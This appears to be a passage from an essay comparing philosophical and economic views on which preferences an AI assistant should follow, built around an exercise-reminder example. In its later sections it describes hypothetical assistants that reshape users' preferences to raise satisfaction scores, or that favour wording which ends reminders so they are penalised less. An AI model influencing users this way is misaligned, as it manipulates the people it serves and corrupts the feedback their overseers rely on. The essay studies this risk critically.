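A credible promise that nobody else will see the answer should reduce preference falsification, because the user no longer has an audience to fear. It may reduce social desirability bias much less if the user also wants to look disciplined to themselves. Counterbalancing the wording helps with neither problem if one of the actions is itself more respectable. People can also falsify a preference through their actions, so behaviour doesn't always reveal what they prefer. For example, a user may work late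 all week because their colleagues do, and the log would then match their insincere answer.

### Two systems sharing one user

Online platforms have mostly avoided these problems by recording what people click and watch instead of asking them what they want. They treat more clicks and viewing as a sign that people are getting what they want. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, write that most recommender systems of any importance optimise for the short term, which significantly reduces the long-term value they could provide.

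Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a platform can misjudge what users want from their behavior even when it cares only about their welfare. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been right.

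Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having two systems. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and they treat its preferences as the user's real ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say every such model needs.

A user watches a series of items. While system 2 is still interested, an item is worth v on average, and watching it means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user can't always stop. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1, which moves straight on to the next one before system 2 can decide whether to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

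The first phase of a visit lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and yields v − W for each. The second lasts p/(1 − p) items and loses W for each. Adding the phases gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p·W/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to visit, and stays away if the net value would be negative. The platform can measure the session length but not the net value. The table shows an example with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

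| Content | q | p | Items system 2 wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.50 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.90 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

The last two rows have the same session length, so the platform can't use it to tell them apart, although one kind of content leaves the user with nothing and the other is the best in the table. If a platform raises p to get longer sessions, they will lengthen steadily up to 15 items. If it raises p any further, the user quits and the session length falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users of a service suddenly delete their accounts.

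Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that appeals to system 1 can also be more valuable to system 2. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p, and the other numbers stay as in the first row. The net value then climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5. Session length keeps growing until p is about 0.9, when visits last nearly 19 items and the net value is again zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide until the net value peaks and a bad one after that, and the platform can't see where the peak is.

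Among other simplifications, the model treats all items as random draws from the same pool. It also assumes that system 2 can judge in advance how a visit will turn out, which is hard to reconcile with the shoppers who didn't seem aware of their own inconsistency. The model's main lesson doesn't depend on these assumptions. An assistant could make the same mistake as the platform if it counted answered questions or opened reminders as success.

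Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount of other data could help a platform work out what kind of content it has. The fictional executives in the dialogue by Lyngs and colleagues propose two ways to get this data. One is to interrupt people occasionally and ask how far they are doing what they most want to be doing. The other is to have them review a timeline of their activities and rate how well each matched their ideal. Another character objects that regret might distort these later ratings, because people can regret whatever they did and imagine that the alternative would have been better.

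In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 806 users of Twitter, now X, about posts that the platform's engagement-based ranking had picked for them and about posts they would have seen in a chronological feed. Of the political posts that the ranking picked, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38%. Users slightly preferred the ranking's choices overall, but not its choices of political posts, so their behaviour was a reasonable guide to what they said they wanted except on politics, where it was a poor guide.

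Milli and colleagues also reordered the posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have favoured posts from the user's own side. Stated preferences are also less reliable here because few people would like to tell a researcher that they enjoy angry posts about their opponents. The study can't distinguish users who dislike such posts but click on them anyway from users who like them and won't admit it.

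Poruz Khambatta and colleagues (2023) built two recommendation systems, one based on what people actually preferred and one on what they ideally wanted to prefer. In an experiment with 6,488 people, the ideal-based recommendations got somewhat fewer clicks, but the people who received them felt better off and were more likely to call their time well spent. They were also willing to pay more for the service and more likely to say they would use it again. This is the best evidence here that asking people what they want can lead to results they are happier with, even when it makes their clicks harder to predict. However, most of these outcomes are self-reported, and people who have just described their ideals may feel obliged to approve of recommendations that match them. A stronger test would check whether people were still using the service months later.

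### Sorting the causes of a gap

When the exercise user taps B and then skips the short sessions, at least six explanations are possible. The table lists them and shows how a choice between A and B could help tell them apart.

| Cause | Example | What the choice could show |
|---|---|---|
| Weak will | The user wants to train but gives way on Thursday evening | A switch from B on Sunday to A on Thursday would point to it |
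| Missing information | The user didn't know that short sessions would help | Option B may supply the information, so a change in behaviour afterwards would point to it |
| Changed circumstances | A new task takes up the free hour | A return to B once the task is finished would point to it |
| Obstacle | The gym closes before the user leaves work | Nothing, unless the user can answer "neither of these" |
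| Insincere answer | The user taps B to look disciplined | Nothing |
| Goal no longer held | The user has lost interest in training | Repeated taps on A in quiet weeks would point to it |

A single answer doesn't settle any of these. The question is most useful for detecting changed circumstances and abandoned goals, because the assistant can ask it in different weeks and see whether the answer changes with the date. Even then, a switch from B to A on Thursday could reflect either weak will or a new task, so the assistant would also have to look at what else happened that day.

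Weak will is a real cause, but it is easy to overuse as an explanation. *The Moderating Power of Impulsivity*, a systematic review, found six studies in which people's impulsivity affected how far their intentions turned into behaviour. Sheeran and Webb list many failures that are more ordinary, such as missing a brief opportunity, not making the necessary preparations, or falling back into a habit. People also forget, especially when their attention is divided, as it is likely to be for a user in a deadline week. In one experiment Sheeran and Webb cite, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to do something they had intended to do only five seconds earlier, and 24% forgot when their attention was divided.

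The assistant can sometimes identify the cause by trying a remedy. If a reminder at five o'clock gets the user to train, they had probably forgotten, but if they read it and stay at their desk, there must be another cause. Yang and colleagues found that planning when and how to exercise, and planning for obstacles, formed part of the path from intention to behaviour. So after a tap on B, the assistant could ask "when on Thursday?" If the user can't name a time, the problem may be their schedule rather than their values.

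Researchers cannot treat behaviour as the correct answer in any of these tests, because behaviour has distortions of its own. Defaults affect it, as the retirement savings figures showed, and so do limited options. When a Quickflix customer's first choice was out of stock, the company sent the next film on the list, so the records could show a customer renting something they had wanted less. Sadoff and colleagues ran their experiment in neighbourhoods where fruit and vegetables were hard to get, so residents' usual shopping could have understated how much they liked these foods.

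The same mistake would affect some of the exercise assistant's users more than others. Conner and Norman's 2025 review reports that intentions predict health behaviour less well among people in more deprived circumstances, possibly because the same goal takes more time, money and effort to reach. An assistant that reads every skipped session as a sign of what the user values would be more likely to conclude that poorer users don't care about their health.

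## Arguments about which preference should count

When the exercise user taps B, skips the short sessions and later wishes they had done them, the assistant could follow what they said, what they did or what they later wished they had done. Measuring the differences more precisely won't show which it should follow. Philosophers and economists have defended several answers, and some deny that there is a true preference to find.

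### Letting behaviour decide

One argument for counting behaviour is that people have more reason to choose carefully when they bear the consequences than when they are only answering a question. Tapping B takes a second, but users who skip a session lose some fitness, and attending one takes time they could have spent working towards a deadline.

Economists who judge welfare by people's choices also have a moral argument. Thoma (2020) describes it as epistemic humility about other people's interests, since these economists don't have to claim to know what is good for others. An assistant that follows the log shows the same restraint by stopping reminders that the user ignores and not lecturing them about their health.

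Thoma also describes the main difficulty, which is that people choose differently in contexts that don't seem to differ in any way that matters. If the exercise user trains when a session is already in the calendar and skips when it isn't, their behaviour supports both policies. The assistant also fills in the calendar, so it would be deferring to a choice it had partly made itself.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest keeping behaviour as evidence of preferences, but treating many apparent mistakes as a sensible use of limited time and attention, and giving more weight to decisions people made after longer thought. They think this may also avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it limits the kinds of error a person is assumed to make.

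The assistant would still have to recognise when a user had thought harder about a choice. In the kidney experiments, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, so a slow answer may only mean that the decision was close. And an assistant that discounts hasty choices is already judging by what the user would do if they thought harder, rather than by what they do.

### Desires a person disowns

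The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of how someone can act on a desire and still disown it. In a 1971 article, he argued that persons, unlike other creatures, can form second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a second-order volition as wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

Frankfurt describes an addict who takes a drug but wishes he didn't give in to his craving. Like the smoker who wishes to quit, he acts on a desire he doesn't identify with. If the user with the exercise goal wants to resist the pull of the inbox on Thursday evening, an assistant that goes quiet after a skipped session makes it easier for them to act on a desire they disown.

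Frankfurt was writing about free will, so applying his account to what an assistant should do requires a further argument. Tapping B doesn't show that the user has a second-order volition, because they may just like the idea of short sessions. To find out, the assistant would have to ask something like "If you feel like skipping on Thursday, should I try to talk you out of it?"

The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are still only desires, so it is unclear why they should count as what the person as a whole wants. The user might want to want exercise because an advert made them feel guilty, and might be better off without that wish.

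According to the philosopher Scanlon, Frankfurt's later articles hold that when these higher-order attitudes conflict, what matters is which one the person wholeheartedly identifies with. This test works for an addict who firmly opposes his craving. It helps less in a value conflict, because a user who has promised their team a draft and themselves three sessions may be wholeheartedly committed to both.

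### What the user would want if they knew more

A third group of philosophers and economists would follow the user's idealised preferences, the ones they would have with full information and clear thought, rather than the tap or the skipped session. The economist John Harsanyi held that a person's own preferences are the only standard for what is good for them, but he meant their idealised preferences. The philosopher Richard Brandt asked whether a desire would survive if the person repeatedly and vividly brought the relevant facts to mind.

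In Peter Railton's version, the preference that counts is the one a fully informed you would want you to have in your actual position. In his example, Lonnie, a traveller, feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids instead.

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that these theories are appealing because the motivations that count are the person's own, however idealised the circumstances. The theories therefore don't imply that something is good for a person who could never care about it. Rosati (1995) calls them "Ideal Advisor" accounts and notes that they also seem to offer a way to compare very different lives.

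The philosopher David Sobel doubts that any advisor could make the comparison. He argues that we can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one can leave us unable to experience another without bias. Someone who has spent ten years training for triathlons may no longer be able to learn what it is like to care mostly about work. The advisor would have to live one life, forget it, live the next, and then remember them all at once. It isn't obvious that this advisor's verdict should count for anyone else.

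Murphy (1999) quotes another worry of Sobel's, that idealisation removes limitations that help shape what we can value. A person with unlimited energy might not see why finishing a draft on a tired evening matters so much. Murphy concludes that desire-based theories of welfare should not appeal to idealised information at all. Others still defend such appeals, as in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025).

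A defender could reply that the advisor doesn't have to be a person who lives each life in turn, or that most decisions don't require comparing whole lives. The second reply fits the exercise user, who needs only a few facts about one week, such as how much fitness 20 minutes preserves and when the gym closes. The assistant can supply those facts and ask again on a day when the user has slept. It shouldn't act on a guess about what a fully informed user would say, because it could then override both what the user says and what they do while claiming to follow their preferences.

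### No true preference underneath

All of the views so far assume that the user has a preference which noise, temptation or ignorance may hide. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) challenge that assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They criticise behavioural economists who treat people's inconsistent choices as mistakes and then reconstruct what they would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this approach implicitly treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that neither psychology nor philosophy supports this model.

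A user might pick whichever option comes first on the screen. We can call that a mistake, but correcting it doesn't establish which option they prefer. If the user knew all about order effects and reasoned perfectly, they would know that the order is no reason to pick A or B, but they could still have no preference between the two. Anyone who insists that the user must have a preference assumes that the inner agent exists without showing that it does.

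The philosopher Daniel Hausman disputed the criticism, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged in their reply, *On the Econ within*, that he does not fully endorse the approach they were attacking. A later article, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, answers the criticism more directly. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural account, purifying a preference means making a person's attitudes fit together, which doesn't require a second agent inside them.

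This removes the strange psychology but leaves the practical problem. Suppose the user says that wording shouldn't affect their plans, yet picks B when the assistant writes "keep" and A when it writes "comes first". These attitudes conflict, but the user could resolve that by settling on either option. Coherence is therefore a reason for the assistant to point out the inconsistency, but not to resolve it in favour of training.

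Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In their account, a person first evaluates the options separately by each value they hold, then weighs those evaluations against each other where they can, and then decides. The exercise user may be quite sure that a short run is better for their health and that a free evening is better for the draft. To answer the framing question, they have to weigh the two, and the weights may hold only for this deadline.

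Sometimes people can't weigh two values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democracy where you risk severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom. It may be that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good either. The standard way to distinguish this from indifference is to improve one option slightly. If a user is indifferent between short gym sessions and none, a small bonus, such as a gym nearer the office, should lead them to choose the sessions. If they remain torn, they probably can't compare the two values on a single scale, and the assistant shouldn't store a ranking of work and health.

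Preferences also change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that aiming for informed preferences accounts for a user who learns something, but not for one whose values drift or who has stopped wanting exercise because their job never left time for it. They conclude that an assistant with a broad role should follow standards for what a good assistant does, agreed on by the people affected.

Standards for a role can be as contested as preferences. A good personal trainer would push the exercise user on Thursday, whereas a good secretary would move the session without comment. The user could at least say which one the assistant should resemble, and people already hire human helpers on that basis.

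### Judging which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked people which of two values is wiser, rather than which option they prefer. They wanted to guide the behaviour of language models by what people endorse, and they tested the method with 500 Americans matched to the population by age, sex and political affiliation.

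Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT, about abortion, a child who refuses to do homework, or the weapons that rioters used on January 6. GPT-4 interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider when it replies, then turned their answers into a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to. The card for "igniting curiosity", for example, includes signs of genuine curiosity and chances to guide someone towards their passions. A card is less ambiguous than a single word such as "health" because it shows what someone who holds the value would look for.

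The researchers call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. This might happen because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one, or balances it against other things that matter. GPT-4 wrote stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. Each participant read three of them and answered yes, no or not sure when asked whether the person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers recorded a link between the two values in a network they call a moral graph.

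The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 links, with only one small loop of circular judgements. About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well. A second 89% figure is harder to interpret because the paper defines it in two ways. In the main text, it is the share of participants who thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, it is the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. Someone could easily think their value's position was fair and still prefer it to the winner, just as voters can accept that an election was fair and still prefer the candidate who lost.

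The word "wiser" avoids part of the wording problem because participants must judge whether a change of values is an improvement, so they can't answer just by naming the value they like. But the wording of the stories now matters more than the wording of the options. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. In one, a person who believes in discipline feels "exhausted and uninspired" until astronomy awakens their curiosity. A writer could just as easily describe someone who drifts from hobby to hobby until they discover discipline.

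GPT-4 also proposed which values belonged together and which might improve on others. The near absence of loops may therefore reflect GPT-4's consistency as much as agreement among participants. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by showing half the participants each story in reverse. If most people approved of the change in both directions, their answers would reflect the stories rather than the values.

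An assistant could adapt the method by asking the user in the exercise example to compare two people, one who learned to keep exercising before deadlines and one who learned to skip it. It would have to write both stories with equal care. Even then, it would learn only which person the user admires. The study didn't test whether people later act on the values they call wiser.

### When a question changes the user

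These methods all risk changing what they measure. In some of the choice blindness experiments, people moved towards answers they had never given, and a story about becoming wiser is openly persuasive. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if we judge a system only by whether it satisfies people's preferences, we can't tell whether it respects their agency or has shaped what they want.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. For an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about health might be easier than continuing to encourage her to eat well. Alice would end up satisfied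 with an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the first request.

In this model, a person's state of mind determines how they value each of the AI's actions, and those actions can change the state of mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the exercise assistant can send weekly messages praising people who put work first. The user dislikes the messages at first, and a week of them is worth −1. After one week the user comes to like them, and a week of them is then worth +1. A week without messages is always worth 0. Over ten weeks, the messages score as follows.

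| Whose view judges all ten weeks | Score for the messages |
|---|---|
| The user's view at the start | −10 |
| The user's view at the time, week by week | +8 |
| The user's view at the end | +10 |

Under the last two rows, the assistant should send the messages. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained for long-term engagement resemble the second row, and that standard training on human feedback resembles the third. The third row poses a problem for any assistant that checks its work by asking after the deadline, "Are you glad I left you alone?" The user may be glad because the assistant persuaded them. To detect this, the assistant needs to compare the result with deadlines when it did nothing. Carroll and colleagues use the same comparison to define influence.

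Judging by the user's first view isn't safe either, because it can lock in whatever the user wanted when they set the assistant up. Someone who set it up during a desperate month at work might spend years with an assistant that discourages training. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards, one of which uses a single privileged set of preferences, as the idealised views do. They find that each standard either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

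The most cautious rule they propose allows influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. The AI may follow a policy only if

value of the policy, judged by θ ≥ value of doing nothing, judged by θ

for every state of mind θ that the person could come to have. The weekly messages fail this test because the user's first view scores them at −10.

The same test can roughly separate questions that help a user reflect from questions that manipulate them. The assistant can check whether a user who leans towards A and one who leans towards B would both prefer this question to none. A question that states what the user gains and gives up under each plan probably passes, and it may tell them about an option they hadn't considered. "Dedicated people finish the job first" fails because a user who leans towards B would object to it.

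The developer's incentives also matter. If training penalises the assistant for every dismissed reminder, the assistant will do better when users pick A, because A ends the reminders. The developer should then be especially suspicious of wording that leads many users to pick A.

Carroll and colleagues admit that doing nothing may be the only policy that satisfies their general rule, and this test has the same drawback. A user who resents any question about a skipped session would veto every framing question, including ones they would later be grateful for.

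### What each view tells the assistant to do

The table applies each view to the user who tapped B, skipped the sessions and regretted it.

| View | What to store | What to do before the next deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour decides | "Skips training before deadlines" | Send no reminders |
| Disowned desires don't count | "Wants help when tempted to skip", if the user confirms it | Remind them, and object once if they try to cancel |
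| Informed preferences | What they chose after learning the relevant facts | Explain what a short session achieves, then ask when they are rested |
| No true preference | Each choice, with its wording and circumstances | Keep both plans easy to choose, and follow the one they pick |
| Standards for the assistant's role | Their reasons, and the kind of help they asked for | Push like a trainer or reschedule like a secretary |
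| The wiser value | The value they endorse for deadline weeks | Suggest a plan that fits it |
| Unambiguously desirable influence | What they wanted before and after the assistant stepped in | Hold a free slot, if they wouldn't mind it either way |

The views differ most on what an assistant should do when the user tries to cancel at six o'clock on Thursday. An assistant that follows behaviour, or that denies there is a true preference, lets them cancel without comment. One that follows Frankfurt objects if the user asked it to in advance. One that follows informed preferences needs to know whether the user is cancelling from exhaustion or because they have learned something since Sunday, such as that the deadline has moved forward.

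An assistant that follows a user's behaviour may intervene more than one that follows their statements. Suppose the user taps A, asks for silence and then trains anyway. An assistant that relies on the log would conclude that they want to train before deadlines and might start booking sessions, while one that relies on their statements would leave them alone.
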